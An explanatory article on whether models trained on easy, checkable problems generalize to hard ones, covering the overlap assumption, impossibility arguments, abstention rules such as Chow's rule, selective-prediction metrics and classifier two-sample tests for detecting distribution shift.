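# Detecting hard problems that lie outside the training data, and abstaining on them

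## Why easy problems may not settle the answers to hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalization is the ability of a machine-learning model to solve hard problems after training only on easy ones. It matters because people can write reliable answers for some problems but not for others. A teacher can mark a school addition exercise in seconds, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites specialized physics questions that people with doctorates, or studying for them, can get wrong as much as 40% of the time. Answers that unreliable make poor training data, so developers often train on the problems they can check and hope that what the model learns carries over to the rest.

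That hope matters more as AI systems take on work that their users cannot mark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses AI agents that do research on the safety of other AI systems. Much of that research has no clear marking scheme, and people make systematic errors when judging it. The paper describes two ways to train an agent for such work. Developers can improve the human judgement, for instance by splitting a task into parts that people can mark, or they can train the agent on an easier task and rely on the skill transferring.

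When nobody knows whether the skill has transferred, a cautious fallback is to let the model abstain, either by openly declining to answer or by passing the problem to someone else. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

### Support and overlap

The model is trained on problems with reliable answers, drawn from an easy distribution P, and then used on harder problems, drawn from a hard distribution Q. The correct answer to problem $x$ is $f(x)$. The support of P is the set of inputs that P can produce, and an out-of-support input is one outside that set. Overlap holds if P can produce every problem that Q can produce.

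The mix of questions changes between training and use, but the correct answer to each question stays the same. This is called covariate shift, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that the guarantees statisticians prove for it often assume overlap. Under overlap, a large enough sample from P will include problems like those in Q, even if they are rare, whose labels are direct evidence about the hard questions. Without overlap, the model extrapolates, answering an out-of-support input by extending a pattern it learned inside the support. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans taken before 2019, which may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes because no scan in its training data showed them.

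Overlap tends to fail for hard problems because of the definitions. P includes only problems that somebody can answer reliably, so a problem that nobody can answer reliably is out-of-support. It may still resemble the easy problems in wording, length and subject, and that may be good enough in practice, but a user who relies on this resemblance has no general guarantee.

### Two rules for addition

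Suppose that P produces pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, each with its correct sum. Here are two rules that a model might learn from them:

- Rule A: add the two numbers.
- Rule B: keep only the last four digits of each number, and add those.

Both rules give 5,801 for 2,345 + 3,456. They agree on every other pair in the support too, because rule B cuts nothing off numbers with four or fewer digits. For 12,345 + 23,456, rule A gives 35,801, but rule B still gives 5,801. Even if the training set contained all 100 million pairs in the support, all labeled correctly, both rules would score perfectly, so more four-digit sums do not help tell them apart.

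The argument does not depend on arithmetic. Take any two rules $f_1$ and $f_2$ that agree on the support of P and differ at some input $x$ outside it. The training data look exactly the same whichever rule is the true one. So a training method, even one that makes random choices, returns its answer $h(x)$ with the same probabilities in both cases. Whatever $h(x)$ turns out to be, it cannot equal both $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$. For a method that always answers, this means

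$$\Pr[h(x) \neq f_1(x)] + \Pr[h(x) \neq f_2(x)] \geq 1,$$

and so under at least one of the rules the method errs at $x$ with probability one half or more. If Q produces only inputs on which the rules differ, the same sum holds on average over Q, and the error rate on hard problems is at least one half under one rule or the other. Abstaining is the only response that is wrong under neither. Without a further assumption about which rules are possible, then, no method can promise correct answers off the support.

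None of this shows that a model will get 12,345 + 23,456 wrong. Most people would bet on rule A because it is simpler, but that is an assumption about $f$ that doesn't come from the labelled data. Which rule is simpler also depends on the system doing the computing. For a network that only ever processes four columns of digits, rule B is simpler. Real networks have had mixed results. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, but training on 30-digit sums did carry over to 60 digits. Past a certain threshold, more training data made little difference.

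It may be impossible to compute how long the training problems must be for a learner to get longer ones right. Earlier theory showed that for some classes of rules a learner eventually succeeds as its training inputs grow longer, but *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) points out that the inputs may need to be impractically long. Yang and colleagues then proved a stronger negative result for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Suppose a learner has every string up to length N, correctly labelled, and knows an upper limit on the size of the true program. Only finitely many programs fit within that limit, so some N is long enough to determine the labels of all longer strings. But even for two-layer transformers, no algorithm can compute that N from the limit. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions,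 which Matiyasevich proved no algorithm can do.

So even a developer who knows that the true rule is short cannot, in general, tell how much easy data would be enough. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) shows that, for certain classes of grammar, the same obstacle arises not only with length but with every computable way of arranging inputs in growing stages, which would include any mechanical ranking from easy to hard. Stronger assumptions do restore a guarantee. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers compute with fixed numerical precision and agree on inputs up to a certain length, they must agree on all inputs.

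### Unfamiliar, hard and wrong

The two-rules argument concerns problems unlike the training data. People also worry about problems that are hard for humans and problems that a given model will probably get wrong. These three properties are easy to confuse, but a problem can have any one of them without the other two.

An input can be unfamiliar without being hard. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shift from handwritten to typed characters. Typed letters are new to a model that learned from handwriting, but people read them easily, their correct labels are unchanged, and a decent model may well get them right.

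Some problems are hard for people but easy for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compares the school level of exam questions with the results of thousands of language models on them. One college-level question describes an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one reactant to another and asks for the enzyme's class. Most adults could not say that it is a transferase, but for models the question is in the easiest tenth of its dataset, presumably because enzyme classes are standard textbook material and appear often in training text.

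The same data contain the opposite case. A third-grade science question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The correct answer is that the ball speeds up. The question is ordinary, yet it falls in the hardest tenth of its dataset, and two large open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, got it wrong.

Training can also improve a model's results on harder problems without helping it on problems in an unfamiliar representation. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes models trained on planning tasks up to a set level of complexity. Almost every training method improved results on more complex tasks in the same representation. When the representation changed instead, the gains were close to zero or negative.

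An overseer, the person or institution that must decide which of a model's answers to rely on, needs to avoid relying on wrong ones. But nobody can tell that an answer to a hard problem is wrong without already having the right answer. Unfamiliarity is easier to measure because it requires only the questions, and the two-rules argument gives a reason to care about it. However, a detector for unfamiliar inputs would flag the typed letters but not the rolling ball.

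### How far easy training has carried in practice

That no method can promise correct extrapolation leaves open how often extrapolation works. In early 2024 the evidence looked encouraging. Hase and colleagues tested models on hard questions after giving them no examples, easy examples or hard examples. They summarized the results as the supervision gap recovered,

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}},$$

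where every term is accuracy on the hard questions. If a model scored 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples would have recovered 80% of the gap. On four datasets of science, trivia and mathematics questions, the model Llama 2 70B usually recovered between 70% and 100%, in some cases from ten examples in the prompt. The figure fell with distance. On college science and mathematics questions it was 74% when the examples came from eighth grade and 57% when they came from third grade.

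Hase and colleagues suspect that the easy examples teach the model little new. They think it picks up the relevant knowledge in pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict a huge body of text, and that the examples draw that knowledge out. If so, the result is good news for practitioners but weak evidence about extrapolation, because the model learned from far broader material than the easy set. They also could not rule out that the pretraining text included some of the hard test questions with their answers.

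A second hopeful result came from training a model to judge solutions. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. A judge trained only on the easy levels still helped to pick out correct solutions at the hard levels, where its advantage over a simple majority vote was larger. When such a judge supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 34.0% on the whole test, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier model of this kind, which had trained on all five levels. But accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% at the easy levels and only from 14.9% to 16.0% at the hard ones, so most of the gain was on the kind of problem that people had labelled.

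Kordi and colleagues, writing in November 2025, suspected that human ratings of difficulty had blurred the picture. They replaced them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. Here the students were language models. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

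$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question gets it right half the time, and one that is two units more able gets it right 88% of the time. Fitting means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain a large table of right and wrong answers. Their table came from a public leaderboard, with results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six datasets. The ranking that came out was very stable: refitting with a random quarter of the models left the order of the questions almost unchanged.

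They then sorted each dataset by difficulty, cut it into ten equal bins, fine-tuned a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the other nine. The score was the change in accuracy relative to the same model without that training. Gains were largest when the training and test bins were neighbours. They shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and in places the training lowered accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins but got rapidly worse from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. There were exceptions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the gains carried over moderately well for Qwen models but mostly did not for Llama models. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, training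 on any bin changed almost nothing.

The ranking also showed that human measures of difficulty are a very poor guide to what is hard for models. Rank correlations between the models' difficulty and measures such as school grade, expert rating or length were mostly below 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. But the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 in MATH, so a measure that tracks model difficulty in one dataset may not do so in another. A test set that people call hard therefore contains many questions that are easy for models, and Kordi and colleagues think this is one reason the 2024 results looked so good.

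That is probably only part of the explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried one model-based measure of difficulty, and transfer remained strong. The baselines differ too, since the 2024 figure compares easy training with hard training, whereas the 2025 heatmaps compare any training with none. The 2025 models had also already been instruction-tuned, which left less for further examples to elicit. Both findings can hold at once. On ARC, easy examples did as well as hard ones in the earlier study, and neither helped much in the later one. The 2025 experiments also stop at 14 billion parameters and use only supervised fine-tuning on single bins, which have about 75 questions each in the smallest dataset.

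Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and gets a reward for success, may generalize further from easy problems to hard ones. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports robust transfer between easy and hard tasks within a single simulated environment, although training on the hard tasks usually gained more, by 8.7 points in one case. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a small model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled by three rotations also solved some scrambled by four and five. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a model that started from a tenth of the easy labelled problems, then trained itself in rounds, and beat both supervised and unsupervised baselines in mathematics. However, a cube scrambled by five rotations is similar to one scrambled by three, so the cube result fits the pattern that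 transfer works best between similar problems.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test sets are also too clean. In one experiment, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that runs on a language model's internal activations, to separate true from false comparisons of numbers by size. They then applied it to statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They prompted for factual correctness, but the probe's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. This is the two-rules problem outside arithmetic, since many ways of sorting statements give the same answer on whether seven is larger than five but different answers on political statements.

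The researchers could catch that error because fact-checkers had already labelled the statements. All the other scores above also come from hard questions to which somebody knew the answers. Hase and colleagues concede that their findings may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort yields accurate labels, such as unsolved scientific questions. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can directly measure transfer on a task where nobody can evaluate the result. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method may fail on such a task without anyone noticing until the consequences are severe.

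## Deciding when an answer is worth giving

Errors on hard problems can go unnoticed, so someone has to decide in advance how likely to be right an answer must be before the model gives it. That depends on the harm a wrong answer would do, the harm of giving no answer, and who would bear each. In a hospital where doctors put questions to a model, a wrong answer can harm a patient. If the model abstains, a specialist has to look at the question, which costs the hospital money and makes the patient wait. The model's developer bears neither consequence directly and may care more about benchmark scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a benchmark, an abstention scores the same as an error, so a model tuned to score well on it should always guess.

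The cost of abstaining is usually harder to estimate than the cost of a wrong answer. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) note in their survey of the field, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, that it depends heavily on context. The two costs may also come in different units, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. For example, it is not obvious how many hours of a specialist's time equal one misdiagnosis.

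Whether a model should abstain also depends on what happens afterwards. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, set the value of abstaining equal to the value of the fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model. On hard problems the fallback may be poor. Suppose that an error has a loss of 1, that asking an expert adds a loss of 0.05, and that the expert is wrong 40% of the time, the worst rate that Hase and colleagues cite for specialized physics questions. The expected loss from abstaining is then 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, compared with 0.05 if the expert were always right. The loss can therefore differ from one problem to the next, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, allow for this by making it a function of the input.

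### Chow's rule

In 1970 Chow worked out the best policy for given costs. Let a correct answer cost 0, an error 1 and an abstention $d$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer to a particular problem is right. Answering costs $1 - p$ on average and abstaining costs $d$, so answering is cheaper when $1 - p < d$, that is, when

$$p > 1 - d.$$

If the two sides are equal, answering and abstaining are equally good. If $d$ is 1 or more, the model should always answer. On a yes-or-no question, it should always answer if $d$ is more than one half, because the more likely of the two answers is right at least half the time.

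Here are five problems with invented probabilities, and the choices that follow from two values of $d$:

| Problem | $p$ | Expected cost of answering | Choice if $d = 0.1$ | Choice if $d = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | answer | answer |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | abstain | answer |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | abstain | answer |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | abstain | abstain |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | abstain | abstain |

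Answering all five has an expected loss of 1.87. When $d$, the penalty for abstaining, is 0.1, the rule reduces this to 0.42, but never answering would do almost as well, at 0.50. When $d$ is 0.4, the rule has an expected loss of 1.27, compared with 2.00 for never answering. These differences come entirely from the change in $d$, since the model's knowledge is the same in both cases.

The rule depends only on which side of the threshold $p$ falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an abstention penalty of 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An error in estimating $p$ matters when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. If the model put its chance of being right on problem 4 at 0.95 and $d$ were 0.1, it would answer, with an expected penalty of 0.55 instead of the 0.10 for abstaining.

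Models are likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar problems. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish between abstaining because an input is ambiguous, lying near the boundary between two answers, and abstaining because it is out of support, meaning far from anything in the training data. A model can learn from labelled easy problems how often it is right on ambiguous inputs, but not how often it is right on out-of-support ones, such as five-digit sums after training on shorter sums. Chow's rule uses the probability that an answer is right to determine whether to give it, but doesn't provide a way to estimate that probability.

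### The same rule in other units

Language model researchers usually write the rule for when to answer as a scoring scheme. One version gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $c$ for abstaining. If the model has probability $p$ of being correct, answering scores $p$ on average, so it is better than abstaining when $p > c$. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme as a training signal.

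Another version gives nothing for abstaining and subtracts $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. Answering then earns

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. All of these schemes are special cases of one formula. If the three outcomes have values $v_{\text{right}}$, $v_{\text{wrong}}$ and $v_{\text{abstain}}$, the model should answer when

$$p > \frac{v_{\text{abstain}} - v_{\text{wrong}}}{v_{\text{right}} - v_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

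| Scheme | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's costs | 0 | −1 | −$d$ | $p > 1 - d$ |
| Abstention reward | 1 | 0 | $c$ | $p > c$ |
| Error penalty | 1 | −$t/(1-t)$ | 0 | $p > t$ |

An abstention cost of 0.1, an abstention reward of 0.9 and an error penalty of 9 points each require the model to be 90% sure before it answers. In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that query hospital databases, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Conversion mistakes are easy to make. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

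Stating the scoring rule in the prompt does not ensure that a model follows it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models. With a threshold of 75%, all 12 scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

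An institution that cannot put a number on $d$ can instead cap the error rate among the answers given and maximize the number of answers, or require that a minimum share of questions be answered and minimize the errors. Franc and colleagues proved that, when the true probabilities are known, both goals lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's costs: answer when the chance of error is below some threshold, abstain when it is above, and sometimes randomize when it is equal.

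Suppose the average error rate on answered problems can be at most 10%. For the five problems above, answering only the first two gives an average of 8.5%, and always answering the third as well would raise it to 15.7%. The best policy is to always answer the first two and to answer the third 15% of the time, which brings the average to exactly 10%. The third problem has a 30% chance of error, but it can still be answered sometimes because the average for the first two is below the ceiling. A ceiling on the average therefore doesn't limit the risk of error for a person who asks the third question.

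### Measuring a system that sometimes abstains

A selective predictor is a model together with a rule that decides which inputs it answers. Two numbers describe its behaviour. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those:

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr[\text{answers}], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{answers}].$$

Both depend on where the problems come from, so the same system can have very different coverage on the easy and hard distributions.

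Most systems give each problem a confidence score and answer those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold, and researchers often summarize it by the area underneath, where smaller is better. Another common measure, the AUROC, depends only on how the detector ranks problems. Here it is the probability that the detector rates a random problem the model would get wrong as more suspect than a random one the model would get right, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

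Any of these numbers can mislead when read alone. Suppose a model would get 600 of 1,000 hard problems wrong and 50 of 1,000 easy ones. In both sets, a detector flags 80% of the problems the model would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right, and the model abstains on every flagged problem. The penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention.

| System | Problems | Coverage | Selective risk | AUROC | Total cost |
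|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers | hard | 0% | undefined (no errors) | 0.50 | 200 |
| Always answers | hard | 100% | 60% | 0.50 | 600 |
| Answers ten problems, all correctly | hard | 1% | 0% | 0.51 | 198 |
| Uses the detector | hard | 48% | 25% | 0.85 | 224 |
| Uses the detector | easy | 87% | 1.2% | 0.85 | 37 |

The system that never answers makes no errors, and the one that always answers has perfect coverage. The detector has the same AUROC on both sets, because AUROC ignores how many problems of each kind there are. But on the hard set it misses 120 of the 600 errors and lets through only 360 correct answers, so a quarter of what users see is wrong. At these costs the hospital would do better to switch the model off. Moon gives a formula that makes this easy to check. With an abstention reward of $t$, the average gain over never answering is

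$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{accuracy on answered problems} - t).$$

An abstention cost of 0.2 means $t = 0.8$, and the detector's accuracy on the hard set is 0.75, so the gain is negative.

AUROC also depends on which cases count as bad. In out-of-distribution detection, the bad cases are unfamiliar inputs, so a detector could have a perfect AUROC and still be useless for finding errors.

Results from real models show that abstaining often enough to lower the error rate can lose many correct answers. Davidov and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a model's internal states whether its reasoning would end in a correct answer, and stopped the reasoning when the predicted probability fell too low. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, was right 16% of the time when it always answered. When it abstained on 90% of the problems,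 it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. The network was therefore much better than the baselines at picking out problems the model would get right. But those correct answers covered only 6.4% of all the problems, so the system lost more than half of the correct answers it would have given by always answering, and over a third of the answers it did give were wrong.

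The area under the risk-coverage curve also has flaws. Franc and colleagues explain that it is the average performance of a system whose target coverage is chosen uniformly at random, which is not how a hospital would choose it. It also mixes the model's overall error rate with the quality of the ranking, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes in a study of identifying molecules. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) found that the measure gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence, and can improve while both accuracy and AUROC get worse.

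An example with ten answers, ranked from most to least confident, shows this. The area here is the average selective risk at coverages of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. A system that gets the first and last answers wrong has an area of 0.30. Another that gets the fourth, fifth and sixth wrong makes more errors and has a lower AUROC, 0.43 against 0.50, but its area is 0.26. The first system's area is larger because the error in its most confident answer counts in full at 10% coverage and in part at every higher coverage. The 2024 paper proposes a replacement that depends directly on accuracy and AUROC.

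Even a full risk-coverage curve treats all errors alike. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical curves but differ in usefulness when some errors are more harmful than others. For example, one may misstate a drug's brand name where the other misstates its dose. For someone who has assigned a loss to each outcome, the total loss at the chosen threshold is the first number to look at. Coverage and selective risk then help explain where that loss comes from.

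### Answering only when every surviving rule agrees

The approaches so far accept some errors in order to answer more problems. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what fraction of problems a learner can answer if it must never be wrong. They assumed that the training labels contain no mistakes and that the true rule belongs to a known set of candidates. The learner discards every candidate that disagrees with a training label. It then answers a new problem only if all the remaining candidates predict the same answer, and otherwise abstains.

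If a method answers only when every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer, it can't be wrong when it answers, because the true rule is always one of those rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other method with this property can answer more problems, because a method that answers a problem on which two of those rules differ cannot be certain to be right.

Never being wrong would be worthless if the learner hardly ever answered. For a finite set of $N$ candidates (and at least as many possible inputs), they showed that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of $m$ training problems,

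$$\text{coverage} \geq 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(N \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 training problems and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner answers at least 93% of new problems. There is no such general guarantee for infinite sets of candidates. For straight-line boundaries in the plane, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution of points on two arcs for which coverage is zero however large the training sample is.

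The coverage guarantee assumes that training and test problems come from the same distribution, so it doesn't ensure that the learner will answer any harder problems. Suppose the only candidates are rules A and B for addition, which agree on numbers of up to four digits and differ on longer ones. The learner answers every short sum and declines every longer one, so its coverage is 100% on the easy distribution and zero on the hard one. It is still never wrong, because the argument for correctness applies to each problem separately, wherever the problem comes from.

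The other assumptions are also hard to meet. A single wrong label can eliminate the true rule from the set of candidates. For a large neural network, that set is so large that the remaining candidates will probably give different answers on almost any new input, so the learner would abstain nearly everywhere. A narrower set lets the learner answer more often, but it must still contain the true rule.

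### Which abstentions to limit

A system can avoid errors by abstaining, so any guarantee of few errors must include a limit on abstentions. A developer sets one limit when the problems in training and use come from the same distribution. When easy and hard problems come from separate distributions, the developer can limit abstentions on the easy problems, the hard ones or both.

A limit on how often the system declines easy problems is straightforward to check. The developer sets aside some easy problems and counts how many the system declines. Because the answers are known, the developer can also count false flags, which are declined problems that the model would have got right.

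On hard problems, too, anyone can count abstentions without knowing a single answer, and lower the threshold until the system answers as many as required. The difficulty is promising few errors at the same time. Suppose every hard problem is one on which two possible rules differ, as with the longer sums, and let $a$ be the share that the system answers. As before, the system behaves the same whichever rule is true, and each answer is wrong under at least one of them, so

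$$\Pr[\text{answers wrongly under } f_1] + \Pr[\text{answers wrongly under } f_2] \geq a.$$

If the developer promises that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of hard problems will get wrong answers, whichever rule is true, then $a$ can be at most $2\varepsilon$. An error limit of 1% therefore allows answers to at most 2% of the problems. Overlap would remove this limit, given enough labelled data, and so would a justified assumption that excludes one of the rules, but a better detector would not.

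Some theorists penalize a learner for every wrong answer but penalize abstentions only on ordinary inputs. Heinzler (2025) uses this rule in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, building on work by Goel and colleagues in which an adversary inserts inputs of its choice into a stream of ordinary ones. The adversary can insert as many inputs as it likes, so penalties for abstaining on them would grow without limit.

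Applying this choice to easy and hard problems makes a guarantee possible, but a system can satisfy that guarantee by declining every hard problem. That may be acceptable in the hospital, where a specialist takes over. It is much less useful to an overseer who turned to the model because nobody else could answer.

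## Testing whether a set of hard problems differs from the easy ones

If the easy and hard distributions overlap, a developer with enough labelled data could promise few errors on hard problems, so it helps to know how far the hard problems differ from the easy ones. A developer can test this with a sample of each kind, without needing any answers.

The classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If the classifier beats chance on problems it did not train on, the samples probably come from different distributions. The idea dates from 2003, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set it out as a procedure:

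1. Pool equal numbers of easy and hard problems, without their answers, and label each "easy" or "hard" according to its set.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training half and a test half.
3. Train a classifier on the training half to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test half.
5. Compute a p-value, the probability of an accuracy at least this high if the two distributions were identical.

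If the distributions are identical, there is nothing to learn, so each guess is right with probability one half. The number of correct guesses out of $n$ then follows a binomial distribution. For large $n$, the accuracy is roughly normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n})$.

Suppose a developer has 200 easy and 200 hard problems and holds out 100 of each. The classifier labels 116 of the 200 held-out problems correctly, an accuracy of 58%. The standard deviation of the accuracy under chance is 0.035, so the result is $0.08/0.035 \approx 2.3$ standard deviations above chance, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.01. At the usual 5% significance level, the developer concludes that the sets differ.

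The calculation assumes that the test problems are independent, but collections of problems often violate this. A textbook may contain ten versions of one exercise with different numbers. If some versions land in the training half and others in the test half, the classifier can recognize the exercise, and the p-value comes out too small. The developer should keep each family of related problems in one half. A safer way to get the p-value is to shuffle the labels many times, moving whole families together, rerun the test each time, and count how often the shuffled accuracy is at least as high as the real one. The nearest-neighbour test in *ASK-NN* (2026), which is related to this one, had a false-alarm rate that could drift from the intended level on real text, and shuffling the labels corrected it.

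### From accuracy to distance

A p-value of 0.01 is evidence that the sets differ, but it is no measure of how much. A better measure is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they share nothing. Let $A$ be the set of problems that the classifier labels "easy". With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, its accuracy is

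$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}P(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - Q(A)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(P(A) - Q(A)\bigr).$$

So $P(A) - Q(A)$ is twice the classifier's advantage over chance. Since $A$ is only one event and the total variation distance is the maximum over all events,

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) \geq 2\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* that this bound becomes an equality for the best possible classifier. An accuracy of 58% gives an estimated lower bound of 0.16.

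The 58% accuracy is only an estimate, because it was measured on 200 problems. The Wilson limit, a standard 95% lower confidence limit for a proportion, puts the classifier's true accuracy at 52% or more, and the distance at 0.04 or more. Hoeffding's inequality is more conservative and gives a limit just under 50%, so it provides no positive lower bound on the distance. Retraining the classifier with a different random start would also change the accuracy somewhat, so Lu and colleagues report an average over several runs.

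One study applied the test to traffic scenes recorded by self-driving cars, with the driving software held fixed. Scenes from different weeks in one region gave an accuracy of 53.3%, and scenes from different regions gave 66.5%, so the bounds were about 0.07 and 0.33. In the study's synthetic data, accuracies of 53.1% and 64.9% had the same p-value, 0.012, because that was the smallest value possible with the number of reshuffles used. Reports of such a test should therefore include the accuracy and its confidence limit along with the p-value.

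Overlap can hold even when the distance is large, and it can fail when the distance is small. Suppose 90% of the easy problems are algebra and 10% are geometry, while the hard set contains the same problems but is 10% algebra and 90% geometry. A classifier that uses only the topic is right 90% of the time, and the distance is 0.8, yet the easy distribution can produce every problem in the hard set. If instead 99% of the hard set comes from the easy distribution and 1% is unlike anything in it, overlap fails, but the distance is only 0.01 and even the best possible classifier is right just 50.5% of the time.

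### How many problems the test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. If the classifier's true advantage over chance is $\epsilon$ and there are $n$ held-out problems, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation for a 5% significance level is

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - 0.82}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for $n$ at a power of 80% gives these numbers:

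| Classifier's true accuracy | Lower bound on distance | Held-out problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 0.01 | about 62,000 |
| 53% | 0.06 | about 1,700 |
| 58% | 0.16 | about 240 |
| 66.5% | 0.33 | about 55 |

Halving the advantage over random guessing roughly quadruples the number of problems needed to detect it. With 200 held-out problems and a true accuracy of 58%, the developer in the example had a 73% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 problems the chance would have been 30%, so failing to detect a difference would be very weak evidence that the sets are alike.

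These numbers don't include the training half. A flexible classifier can find subtle differences that a simple one may miss, but it needs more problems to train on, which leaves fewer for the test. Accuracy also gives only a lower bound on the distance, so even if one classifier scores 50% on a very large test, another might do better.

### Choosing the features

The developer also has to decide what to give the classifier as input for each problem. One option is the full text. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) does this with a very small language model trained from scratch, so that it can pick up differences in grammar, content and style. Another option is embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. A classifier on embeddings can be simpler, which helps when hard problems are scarce.

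If two sets differ in their embeddings, they also differ as texts, so the lower bound on distance still holds. But texts can differ even when the features computed from them do not. For example, suppose that the hard set for the model trained to add numbers of up to four digits has pairs of random five-digit numbers. A classifier that receives only the last four digits of each number cannot beat chance, because those digits are equally random in both sets. A classifier that receives the number of digits would almost never be wrong.

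The representation also affects which individual cases appear different. Lu and colleagues tried four versions of their embedding, and the classifier's accuracy was between 54% and 56% with each. But when they used the embeddings to locate the kinds of scene that differed, they found almost entirely different regions with a ten-dimensional version than with the 64-dimensional one, and none with a 128-dimensional version.

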